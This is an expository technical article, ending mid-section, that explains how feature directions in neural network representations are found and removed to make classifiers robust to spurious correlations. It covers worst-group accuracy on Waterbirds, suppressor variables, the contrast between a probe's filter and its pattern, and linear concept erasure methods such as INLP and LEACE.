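# Separating relevant from irrelevant feature directions for robustness to distribution shift

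## Representations, linear directions and distribution shift

A neural network classifies an image or a sentence by converting it into a list of numbers, transforming that list repeatedly, and computing an answer from the final version. The list at any stage is a vector, called the network's representation of the input. A property such as the sentiment of a review or the background of a photograph often corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of these vectors. Some properties bear on what the network is supposed to predict, while others just happened to accompany it in the training data. Researchers have therefore tried to separate the relevant directions from the irrelevant ones and remove the latter, in the hope that the network will stay accurate when the data change.

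### From an input to a vector to a score

An image classifier receives a photograph as an array of pixel values. In the simplest kind of layer, the network multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The result is a vector $z$ with $d$ entries, which the next layer takes as its input. For example, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the image model DINOv2 whose final representation has 384 entries.

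The last step is usually a linear readout. For a choice between two classes it computes one score,

$$s(z) = \langle w, z\rangle + b,$$

where $w$ is a learned weight vector, $b$ is a constant, and the inner product $\langle w, z\rangle$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Now take a direction, that is, a vector $v$ of length one. Moving $z$ a distance $t$ along $v$ changes the score by exactly $t\langle w, v\rangle$, whatever the input was. If $w$ is perpendicular to $v$, the change is zero and the readout ignores that direction entirely. Earlier layers are less convenient, because nonlinear layers follow them and the effect of a move along $v$ can depend on where it starts.

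Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that the training loss directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. They fitted linear classifiers at successive depths of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and error on held-out images fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they list. The layers rearrange the information in the pixels but cannot add to it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion printed as raw computer code. The code contains more information than the picture beside it, but a person could not recognize the lion from it in time to escape.

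### Properties as directions

A property corresponds to a direction $v$ if the coordinate $\langle z, v\rangle$ is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. A stronger definition also requires that moving $z$ along $v$ changes the network's behaviour in the corresponding way.

Sentiment in language models is a well-studied case. For *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote templated film reviews containing positive or negative words and recorded the vector that GPT-2, a small language model, computed at the adjective. They estimated a sentiment direction by five methods. The two closest estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), the two furthest apart had 0.73, and none had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction. In ordinary web text, position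 along these directions separated positive from negative tokens (words or word fragments) with 78% to 89% accuracy, depending on the method, as judged by GPT-4. This test covered only the tokens with the most extreme values, so it is good evidence for the two ends of the scale but provides little evidence about the large neutral middle.

Feature directions rarely line up with single neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. If it holds, the directions cannot all be exactly perpendicular, only nearly so, and deleting one also removes a small part of others.

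The linear representation hypothesis generalises from cases like sentiment to the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the current use of the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues and separate a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is almost certainly false for today's language models, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models place the days of the week in order around a circle, which needs two dimensions rather than one. Other features are curved. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*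 (2026), for example, a model represents a count along a rippling curve. The circle of weekdays may not be continuous, however, because Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekdays behave like seven separate states, with nothing meaningful between them.

The weak version has the opposite problem, because no single counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues propose testing the claim one case at a time, for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples shows how much the choice of feature matters. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers did poorly at telling black pieces from white ones (62–75%), but reached 99% at identifying which pieces belonged to the player about to move. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right. The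 exceptions also don't rule out deleting a feature. A circle still lies inside a plane, so one can delete the plane, though this also removes whatever else the network stored there.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The relevant kind here involves a spurious feature, which predicts the target in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

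*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds to study reliance on spurious features. Its images were made by pasting birds from one collection of photographs onto scenes from another. The target is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the spurious feature is the background, which is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier can label most training images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

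The two types of bird and two backgrounds combine to make four groups. Suppose we test a classifier on 1,000 new images with the same 95-to-5 skew as the training data. The counts below are invented.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 750 of 760 correct (98.7%) | 30 of 40 correct (75.0%) |
| Waterbird | 4 of 10 correct (40.0%) | 186 of 190 correct (97.9%) |

Overall, the classifier gets 970 images right, an accuracy of 97%. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four cells, is 40%. This failure barely lowers the average because waterbirds on land make up only 1% of the images. These numbers are invented but plausible. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

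Now keep the classifier and its four group accuracies as they are, and change only the mix, so that 95% of each bird type appears on the "wrong" background. Overall accuracy drops to about 70%. Nothing about the classifier has changed. In general, if group $g$ has accuracy $a_g$ and makes up a share $q_g$ of the new data, overall accuracy is

$$\sum_g q_g a_g \;\geq\; \min_g a_g ,$$

so the worst-group figure is a floor under every possible remixing of the four groups. This is the main reason for preferring it to the average. It also explains the balanced test set, because an accuracy estimated from ten images, like the 40% in the table, would be mostly noise.

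Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy only if the kinds of images within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell noticeably. The paper also notes a known error in the Waterbirds dataset, which labels three landbird species as waterbirds. Small differences between methods on Waterbirds therefore deserve little weight.

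The benchmark is still in regular use, often in a harder form. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a setting with no minority images in training, and Fel and colleagues built their own version in which bird and background match perfectly. When they match perfectly, a model can fit the training labels equally well using either the bird or the background, so the information needed to distinguish the two has to come from elsewhere. Other benchmarks share the four-group design or something close to it. Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, which contains celebrity faces, with hair colour as the target and gender as the spurious feature, and MultiNLI, which contains sentence pairs in which words like "never" tend to occur with the contradiction label.

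### Finding a direction and deleting it

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict some property from a network's representations without changing the network. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed throughout the network. If a probe for "water or land" scores well on held-out images, the background is decodable at that layer. However, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that the presence of information does not explain how the network uses it to produce an output.

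An even simpler way to get a direction is difference in means, which subtracts the average representation of inputs without the property from the average representation of inputs with it. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of inputs "without" a property such as positive sentiment: those with the opposite property (negative reviews) and those where it is merely absent (text with no sentiment). The two comparisons may give different vectors.

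The choice of examples matters at least as much. Suppose each representation is the sum of a bird part, $+u$ for waterbirds and $-u$ for landbirds, and a background part, $+v$ for water and $-v$ for land, with both birds equally common. In a training set with the 95-to-5 skew, the mean representation of the water images minus that of the land images is $2v + 1.8u$. Nearly half of this supposed background direction comes from the bird part, so deleting it would damage the feature the classifier needs. Fel and colleagues avoid the problem by showing each of 64 birds on both backgrounds. The bird part then cancels, and in the toy calculation the difference is exactly $2v$.

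Projection is the deleting step. With $v$ now scaled to length one, the map

$$z \;\mapsto\; z - \langle z, v\rangle v$$

sets the coordinate along $v$ to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ alone. For example, if $z = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the coordinate is 2 and the result is $(0.8, -0.6)$. This is an orthogonal projection. An oblique one also deletes $v$ but protects some other chosen subspace, which is useful when the feature worth keeping is not perpendicular to the feature to be removed. A linear readout applied after the orthogonal projection gives the old score minus $\langle z, v\rangle\langle w, v\rangle$, so the deletion matters only to the extent that the readout had weight on $v$ and the input had a coordinate there.

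Ablation means removing a component of the representation, or setting it to a fixed value such as its average over a dataset, and observing how the output changes. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction, a language model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. A sensible control is to delete a random direction as well, since any damage to a representation might reduce performance a little. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) uses this control for an axis running from unpleasant to pleasant in three language models, and only deleting the real axis degraded the sentiment readout. This readout was a separate classifier fitted to the intact model's activations, so the result shows that the deletion removed information the classifier relied on, which is weaker than showing that the model's own answers changed.

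These tools suggest an obvious way to fix the bird classifier. We could photograph a few dozen birds on both backgrounds, or make composite images of them, then take the difference between the mean representations for the two backgrounds and project it out of every representation before the readout. If this removed the background direction, would the classifier stay accurate on new backgrounds?

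## Three senses in which a direction is relevant

Whether the bird classifier would stay accurate depends on what else is removed with the background direction, and calling that direction "irrelevant" doesn't tell us, because the word has several meanings. It could mean that the direction carries no information about the target, that the network ignores it, or that its connection with the target doesn't hold on other data. A direction can be irrelevant in one of these senses and important in another, so deleting it can have unexpected effects.

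### Decodable, used and stable

Let $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and let $v$ be a direction of length one. The direction is decodable if its coordinate covaries with the target:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\langle z,v\rangle,\,y)\neq 0.$$

When the two classes are equally common, this covariance equals $\tfrac12\langle v,\Delta\rangle$, where $\Delta$ is the mean representation of waterbirds minus the mean representation of landbirds. Any direction not perpendicular to $\Delta$ is therefore decodable to some degree. In a representation with 384 entries, a random direction is almost certain to be at least weakly decodable, so the strength of the relation usually matters more than its existence. The definition covers only linear relations. For example, if a coordinate is 0 for every landbird and $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability for each waterbird, its covariance with the target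 is zero even though its absolute value determines the class.

A direction is used if changing the coordinate along it changes the network's output. As the previous section showed, deleting $v$ changes a linear readout's score by $-\langle w,v\rangle\langle z,v\rangle$. If the coordinate is nonzero for at least one input, $v$ is therefore unused exactly when $\langle w,v\rangle=0$. Deletion can flip predictions even when the coordinate hardly varies, because part of the change may be the same for all inputs. For example, if the coordinate averages 5 over the dataset, deletion shifts the scores by $-5\langle w,v\rangle$ on average. Setting the coordinate to its average instead of zero avoids this shift.

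Deleting a direction is only one way to test whether a model uses it. Fel and colleagues list seven, including measuring the slope of the score along $v$, adding noise to the coordinate along $v$, and swapping in another input's coordinate. They prove that for a linear readout on fixed representations, the average squared effect is $\langle w,v\rangle^2$ times a positive constant, provided the coordinate varies. The constant is 1 for the slope and twice the coordinate's variance for the swap. All seven tests therefore identify the same directions as unused.

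The three senses can disagree deeper in a network. Suppose the later layers compute $\max(0,\langle z,v\rangle-1)$, and an input has coordinate $\langle z,v\rangle=0.5$. The slope there is zero and deleting the coordinate has no effect, but replacing it with 3 raises the output from 0 to 2. Anyone who claims that a deep network does not use a direction therefore has to specify both the change to the coordinate and the inputs.

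A direction is stable if its coordinate has the same relation to the target in every environment (data source or condition). A weak version requires that the gap between the class means along the direction, $\langle v,\Delta\rangle$, stays the same. A stricter version requires that a given value of the coordinate implies the same probability of each class in every environment. In Waterbirds, the background is strongly correlated with the type of bird in the training set but uncorrelated with it in the balanced test set, so the background direction fails both versions.

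The three properties also require different evidence. Labelled data from one source are enough to check decodability, and checking use requires access to the network but no labels. Checking stability requires labelled data from at least two environments, or outside knowledge in their place. Even then, a direction that is stable across ten hospitals may still fail in an eleventh.

### When an uninformative direction improves the classifier

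Suppose a network represents each photograph with three coordinates:

$$z_1=y+n+e,\qquad z_2=b,\qquad z_3=n .$$

The two classes are equally common, and $n$ and $e$ are independent, normally distributed noise terms with mean zero and variances 1 and 0.25. We can think of $z_1$ as the bird's apparent brightness, which depends on the type of bird and on the light, and of $z_3$ as a measurement of the light alone. The background is $z_2$, which is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. We can ignore it for now.

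By the first definition $z_3$ is irrelevant. Its covariance with $y$ is zero, and a classifier with access to nothing else could only guess. The sign of $z_1$ is a better clue. The noise in it has variance 1.25 and hence a standard deviation of about 1.12, so the sign is correct with probability $\Phi(1/1.12)=81.4\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. But the difference

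$$z_1-z_3=y+e$$

has a noise standard deviation of only 0.5, and its sign is correct with probability $\Phi(2)=97.7\%$. Deleting the "irrelevant" coordinate from this classifier raises its error rate from 2.3% to 18.6%. Retraining the readout would not help, because $z_1$ is then the only remaining evidence about the bird itself.

Suppose $z_1$ is 1.5. If the light measures 0.5, subtracting it leaves 1, which suggests a waterbird. If the light measures 2.5, subtracting it leaves $-1$, which suggests a landbird. The light determines how to interpret $z_1$, even though it carries no information about the bird on its own.

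Statisticians call a variable like $z_3$ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. The paper also lists lighting and weather as possible suppressors in image classification.

Researchers disagree about whether such a variable should count as important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) defines an important feature as one statistically associated with the target, which excludes $z_3$ even though the best classifier weights it as heavily as $z_1$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) likewise calls it a mistake to read that weight as a sign of importance, and notes that common methods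 for explaining machine-learning models have the same problem. This view makes sense if the goal is to find where the signal is, but it is a poor guide to what to delete, because the classifier needs the suppressor to recover the signal.

The suppressor $z_3$ also protects against some distribution shifts. If the standard deviation of the light triples in a new environment, the accuracy of $z_1$ alone falls from 81.4% to 62.9%, while that of $z_1-z_3$ stays at 97.7%. A method that keeps only directions associated with the target would discard $z_3$ and make the classifier less robust to this shift.

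The reverse case occurs in the same representation. The readout $z_1-z_3$ ignores the direction that weights $z_1$ and $z_3$ equally, because the weights $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ have an inner product of zero. Yet the sum is

$$z_1+z_3=y+2n+e,$$

whose sign gives the correct class 68.6% of the time. A probe would find the type of bird there, and deleting that direction would not change a single score. Trained networks contain such directions too. In a small transformer, for example, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found that a least-squares probe could decode a quantity almost perfectly along directions that barely affected the output.

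Suppose the background feature $z_2$ is included again and matches $y$ in 95% of the training images. The best readout for these data is approximately $z_1-z_3+0.37z_2$, which raises accuracy from 97.7% to 99.2%. In an environment where the background matches only 5% of the time, the same readout's accuracy falls to 90.2%. Without $z_2$, accuracy is 97.7% in both environments. The direction is decodable and used, and it lowers accuracy in the second environment only because its relationship with $y$ is unstable. Real networks can depend on the background much more heavily. On the perfectly matched version of Waterbirds built by Fel and colleagues, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%.

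| Combination | Toy example | Other example | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable but unused | $z_1+z_3$ | Least-squares probe directions found by Emneby and colleagues | Little or no change in output |
| Used but not decodable alone | $z_3$ | Age, in diagnosis from blood pressure | Lower accuracy |
| Used but unstable | $z_2$ | Background in Waterbirds | Slightly lower accuracy on data like the training set, higher where the relation reverses |

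### Why a probe and a difference in means can disagree

The noise-cancelling example comes from a neuroscience paper by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor records a brain signal plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance. The best linear classifier subtracts the second from the first, so both sensors receive weights of the same size. Anyone who reads these weights as a map of brain activity will wrongly conclude that the second sensor recorded the brain signal. In another of their examples, a sensor without class information has a correlation of 0.04 with the class label but receives twice the weight of the informative sensor, which has a correlation of 0.83. The weighted combination has a correlation of 0.92. They were concerned that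 a surgeon who relied on classifier weights could cut in the wrong place.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter from a pattern. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel the noise at the same time, and the cancelling pulls it away from the pattern. For a single extracted signal $\hat s=\langle w,z\rangle$, the pattern is

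$$a\;\propto\;\Sigma w=\mathrm{Cov}(z,\hat s),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representation. For the bird example, using only $z_1$ and $z_3$, this gives

$$\Sigma w=\begin{pmatrix}2.25&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.25\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The filter gives the two coordinates equal and opposite weights, whereas the pattern lies entirely along $z_1$, the only coordinate that changes with the type of bird. The difference in means, $(2,0)$, points the same way as the pattern. A least-squares probe for $y$ points along $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, in the direction $(1,-1)$, which is 45 degrees away. The two directions would always coincide if all coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance, but that is rare in practice.

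Fel and colleagues describe the same contrast as a trade-off. For two equally common groups, a least-squares probe finds the direction whose coordinate has the highest squared correlation with the property, even if the representation varies little along that direction. The difference in means gives the direction that maximises the squared correlation multiplied by the variance. In the bird example, the squared correlation is 0.80 for the probe's direction and 0.44 for the difference in means, and the variances are 0.625 and 2.25. The products are therefore 0.5 and 1.

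In language models, a probe's weights and its pattern can be much further apart than 45 degrees. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and labelled each one by whether copying it into a run without such reasoning produced the right answer. They trained 150 probes to predict this label, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, which correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees.

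The pattern and the difference in means had a median similarity of 0.99, as expected, since for a least-squares probe they are equal by construction. How much each vector depended on the training questions is more informative. To measure this, Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted every probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two most dissimilar versions. The median similarity was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the difference in means.

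*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to concept activation vectors, which are directions meant to represent human concepts inside a network. Researchers usually obtain these vectors from the weights of a linear classifier. Pahde and colleagues instead predict each coordinate of the representation from the concept label, which for a yes-or-no concept gives the difference in means between the two classes. They also show that multiplying one coordinate by 1,000 multiplies the corresponding entry of the pattern by 1,000 but divides the corresponding weight of an unregularised logistic classifier by 1,000.

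To test the vectors, they added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands, so they could compare the representations of the same image with and without the concept. At every convolutional layer of the image model VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern aligned better with the resulting change than a classifier's weights did, while the weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The alignment result partly follows from the test's design, because the average of such changes is itself a difference in means.

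Using the vectors to correct a model is a stronger test. Pahde and colleagues trained models to rely on an artefact and then trained them further with a penalty on the slope of the output along the estimated direction. With a timestamp on every test image, VGG16 classified 28% of skin lesions correctly before the correction. The best classifier-based vector raised this to 37%, and the pattern raised it to 69% but lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points. The difference was much smaller in other cases. For a vision transformer on the same task, the classifier-based vector gave 72% and the pattern 73%. For VGG16 on photographs with real adhesive bandages, they gave 78% and 79%. The pattern was usually at least as good, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on the model and the artefact.

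Fel and colleagues also found an advantage for the difference in means on Waterbirds. They trained readouts on a frozen image model and penalized them for using the background. Worst-group accuracy was about 61% to 63% when they defined the background direction as a least-squares probe would, and more than 94% when they used the difference in means. Directions that gave variance somewhat more weight worked about as well as the difference in means, so the exact formula is probably not critical.

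A poor estimate of the direction can also invalidate a test of whether the network uses the property. In one of Pahde and colleagues' toy examples, a classifier has weights $(1,-1)$ and a concept moves the representation along $(1,1)$. The inner product is zero, so the classifier's output does not depend on the concept. Estimating the concept direction with the pattern leads to this result whatever the orientation of the noise. The noise does tilt the weights of a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, so using those weights as the estimate produces a false finding of sensitivity.

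The difference in means is therefore usually the better choice for deletion, though a probe is better for detecting whether a property is present, as Pahde and colleagues acknowledge. The difference in means still needs suitable data. In the skewed bird dataset of the previous section, nearly half of the supposed background direction came from the birds, and no formula based on the same two averages could have detected this.

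### Why there is no unique split

How a representation splits into relevant and irrelevant parts can depend on what relevance means. In the bird example, if relevance means decodability, we keep $z_1$ and discard $z_3$, and accuracy is 81.4%. If it means use by the readout $z_1-z_3$, we keep the difference and discard the sum, and accuracy is 97.7%.

After choosing a direction to delete, one still has to choose what to preserve. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, and the type of bird moves it along $(1,0)$ while the background moves it along $(1,1)$. An image with one unit of bird and two units of background has the representation $(3,2)$. The orthogonal projection that deletes $(1,1)$ gives $(0.5,-0.5)$. An oblique projection that deletes $(1,1)$ but preserves $(1,0)$ gives $(1,0)$, which is the bird part. Both projections remove the same information, so a readout retrained afterwards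 could in principle do equally well with either, but a fixed readout that takes the first coordinate would give 0.5 after the orthogonal projection and 1 after the oblique one.

Whether a projection is orthogonal depends in turn on the inner product, or equivalently on the choice of coordinates. Rewrite every vector $(p,q)$ in this example as $(p-q,q)$, and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. The network produces the same outputs as before. The bird direction is still $(1,0)$, but the background direction is now $(0,1)$, so the two are perpendicular, and the ordinary orthogonal projection does what the oblique one did in the old coordinates. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, state the general point: for any invertible matrix $T$,

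$$\langle a,z\rangle=\langle Ta,\,T^{-\top}z\rangle,$$

so one can describe the same concept with many different vectors, and the angles between concepts depend on the description. A trained network does not offer complete freedom here, because an operation such as replacing negative numbers with zero acts on individual entries and so singles out particular coordinates. But the fact that two feature directions are perpendicular in a network's own coordinates is weak evidence that the features are independent in any deeper sense. Use is more robust. If a change of coordinates transforms the direction and the readout weights together, $\langle w,v\rangle$ keeps its value.

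The split also depends on the data. Suppose photographers take pictures of waterbirds in brighter light, so that $n$ averages $+0.5$ for waterbirds and $-0.5$ for landbirds. Along $z_1$ and $z_3$, the difference in means changes from $(2,0)$ to $(3,1)$, and the light becomes decodable although the network hasn't changed. Whether to keep the information about light depends on whether photographers elsewhere have the same habit, which we can't learn from this dataset. More varied data narrow the possibilities. Under Rajendran and colleagues' assumptions, $k+2$ suitably different datasets are enough to recover $k$ simple concepts, but only up to an invertible linear map, which leaves the angles between them undetermined.

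## Mathematical analysis: what linear removal guarantees

Projecting out one direction often leaves a property decodable along others. Between 2020 and 2025 researchers developed several methods that remove a labelled property from every direction a linear probe could use, while changing the representation less and less. Let $c$ be the unwanted property, for example $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land, with $z$ still the representation and $y$ the target. (Papers on this subject usually write $x$ for the representation and $z$ for the unwanted property.)

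### Repeated projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts $c$ from the representations.
2. Project the direction of its weight vector out of every representation.
3. Fit a new classifier to the projected representations and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common value of $c$.

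Each new weight vector is perpendicular to all earlier ones, so for a two-valued property every round deletes one more dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word vectors. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate male-associated from female-associated words. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%.

It can take many rounds because a classifier's weights are a filter rather than a pattern. Take the brightness example of the previous section, with the background in place of the bird:

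$$z_1=c+n+e,\qquad z_2=n,$$

where the light $n$ and the other noise $e$ have variances 1 and 0.25 as before. A least-squares classifier uses $z_1-z_2$, so INLP first deletes the direction $(1,-1)$. The sum $z_1+z_2$ survives, and its sign still gives the right background 68.6% of the time. A second round deletes the sum as well, and nothing remains of the representation. Deleting $(1,0)$ would have removed the background in one step and kept $n$.

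The number of rounds also depends on the coordinates. If the network had stored $(z_1-z_2,\,z_2)$, which contains the same information, the classifier's weights would point along $(1,0)$ and one round would be enough. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) gives a construction of this kind and concludes that the count is not a property of the concept alone. A large number of rounds therefore doesn't establish what Ravfogel and colleagues inferred from their experiments, that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions in word vectors.

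INLP can delete many more dimensions than necessary. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) removed information about part-of-speech tags, which have 18 categories, from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, while their own method deleted 17. Even after INLP, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

### Why zero covariance is enough

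Write a linear probe's prediction as $\langle a,z\rangle+b$. Belrose and colleagues say that a representation linearly guards a property if no such probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. Squared error and logistic loss are both convex. They proved that, for a two-valued property,

$$\text{no linear probe beats a constant}\iff \mathbb E[z\mid c=1]=\mathbb E[z\mid c=-1]\iff \mathrm{Cov}(z,c)=0 .$$

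The last two conditions are equivalent because the covariance is a positive multiple of the difference in means, which we can call $\delta$.

If the two classes have equal means and the loss is convex, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for its class cannot increase the expected loss. Because the probe is linear and the class means are equal, this average is the same for both classes, so the replacement is a constant prediction.

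For the converse, we start with a probe that predicts the best constant and give it a small weight vector $a$. With logistic loss and $c$ recoded as 0 or 1, the expected loss initially changes at the rate $-\langle a,\mathrm{Cov}(z,c)\rangle$. If the covariance is not zero, a small step in the direction of the covariance therefore lowers the loss below that of the best constant.

An affine map $z\mapsto Pz+b$ changes $\mathrm{Cov}(z,c)$ to $P\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,c)$, so it removes the property exactly when $P\delta=0$. Deleting one direction is enough for any two-valued property, and deleting 17 is enough for 18 categories.

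The guarantee concerns expected loss, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues originally defined guarding by accuracy. A representation can satisfy the guarantee and still let a linear classifier predict the concept accurately. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for land backgrounds, while for water backgrounds it is 1 nine times out of ten and $-9$ otherwise. Both means are zero, so a probe fitted by logistic regression outputs a constant, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced dataset correctly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, likewise note that a linear score with equal group means can still rank examples informatively. A probe at chance therefore does not prove that no threshold works, although such lopsided distributions may be uncommon in practice.

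### Projecting out the covariance

The simplest method with this guarantee is mean projection, which deletes $\delta$ by orthogonal projection. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared one such projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. Both gave comparable protection against linear classifiers, and the single projection changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP scored better on a test of biased word associations, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that it removes subtler forms of bias, because most effects appeared only after linear guarding was achieved.

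Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, proposed a version for properties with several values, called spectral attribute removal (SAL). Code each example's property as a vector $c_i$, for instance with one entry per category, and subtract the averages from both $z_i$ and $c_i$. Then compute the matrix

$$\Omega=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N z_i c_i^{\top}$$

over the $N$ examples. A singular value decomposition of $\Omega$ gives perpendicular directions in representation space, ordered by how strongly they covary with the property. SAL deletes the first $k$. If $k$ equals the rank of $\Omega$, no covariance remains in the data used for fitting, whereas a smaller $k$ leaves some behind. For a two-valued property the rank is one and SAL is the same as mean projection.

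If the averages are not subtracted, the first direction can simply be the overall mean of the representations. This may explain why, in Shao and colleagues' experiment on word vectors, deleting one direction did not affect gender classification but deleting two reduced its accuracy to 50.2%.

### LEACE and the smallest sufficient change

Mean projection changes nothing perpendicular to $\delta$, but it is usually not the smallest change that removes the property. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), the method of Belrose and colleagues, solves

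$$\min_{P,\,b}\ \mathbb E\,\|Pz+b-z\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(Pz+b,\,c)=0,$$

where $P$ is a $d\times d$ matrix and $b$ a vector with $d$ entries. The solution is

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(z)=z-W^{+}\Pi W(z-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean representation, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, and $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is the whitening matrix, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance one. If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse is used instead. $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of $W\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,c)$, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. The algorithm subtracts the mean, whitens the result, extracts the part correlated with the unwanted property, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from $z$.

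For a two-valued property and an invertible $\Sigma$, this simplifies to

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(z)=z-\frac{\langle \Sigma^{-1}\delta,\;z-\mu\rangle}{\langle \Sigma^{-1}\delta,\;\delta\rangle}\,\delta .$$

LEACE uses the filter $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ to estimate how much of the property an input contains, then subtracts that amount along the pattern $\delta$.

In the two-coordinate example the filter is $(1,-1)$ and the pattern is $(1,0)$. LEACE therefore subtracts $z_1-z_2$ from the first coordinate, which leaves $(n,n)$.

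| Method | Result | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,0)$ | 3.25 |
| Mean projection | $(0,n)$ | 2.25 |
| LEACE | $(n,n)$ | 1.25 |

Any map that removes the background here has to discard $z_1$, so its output can depend only on $z_2$. LEACE fills the empty first coordinate with the best linear estimate of $z_1$ from $z_2$, which here is $z_2$ itself. The refilled coordinate adds no information, but it keeps the representation close to what later layers normally receive. Belrose and colleagues also proved that the same map minimises the change under every norm that comes from an inner product, not just the Euclidean norm.

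LEACE also works for a numerical property such as age, but the guarantee then covers only squared error. If the representation is whitened and has mean zero, LEACE is an orthogonal projection, as *MidSteer* (2026) points out.

### SPLICE and a worked example

LEACE takes no account of the target. If $y$ also covaries with the representation along $\delta$, the deletion reduces the covariance with $y$ as well. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, therefore add a second constraint:

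$$\min_{P,\,b}\ \mathbb E\,\|Pz+b-z\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(Pz+b,c)=0,\quad \mathrm{Cov}(Pz+b,y)=\mathrm{Cov}(z,y).$$

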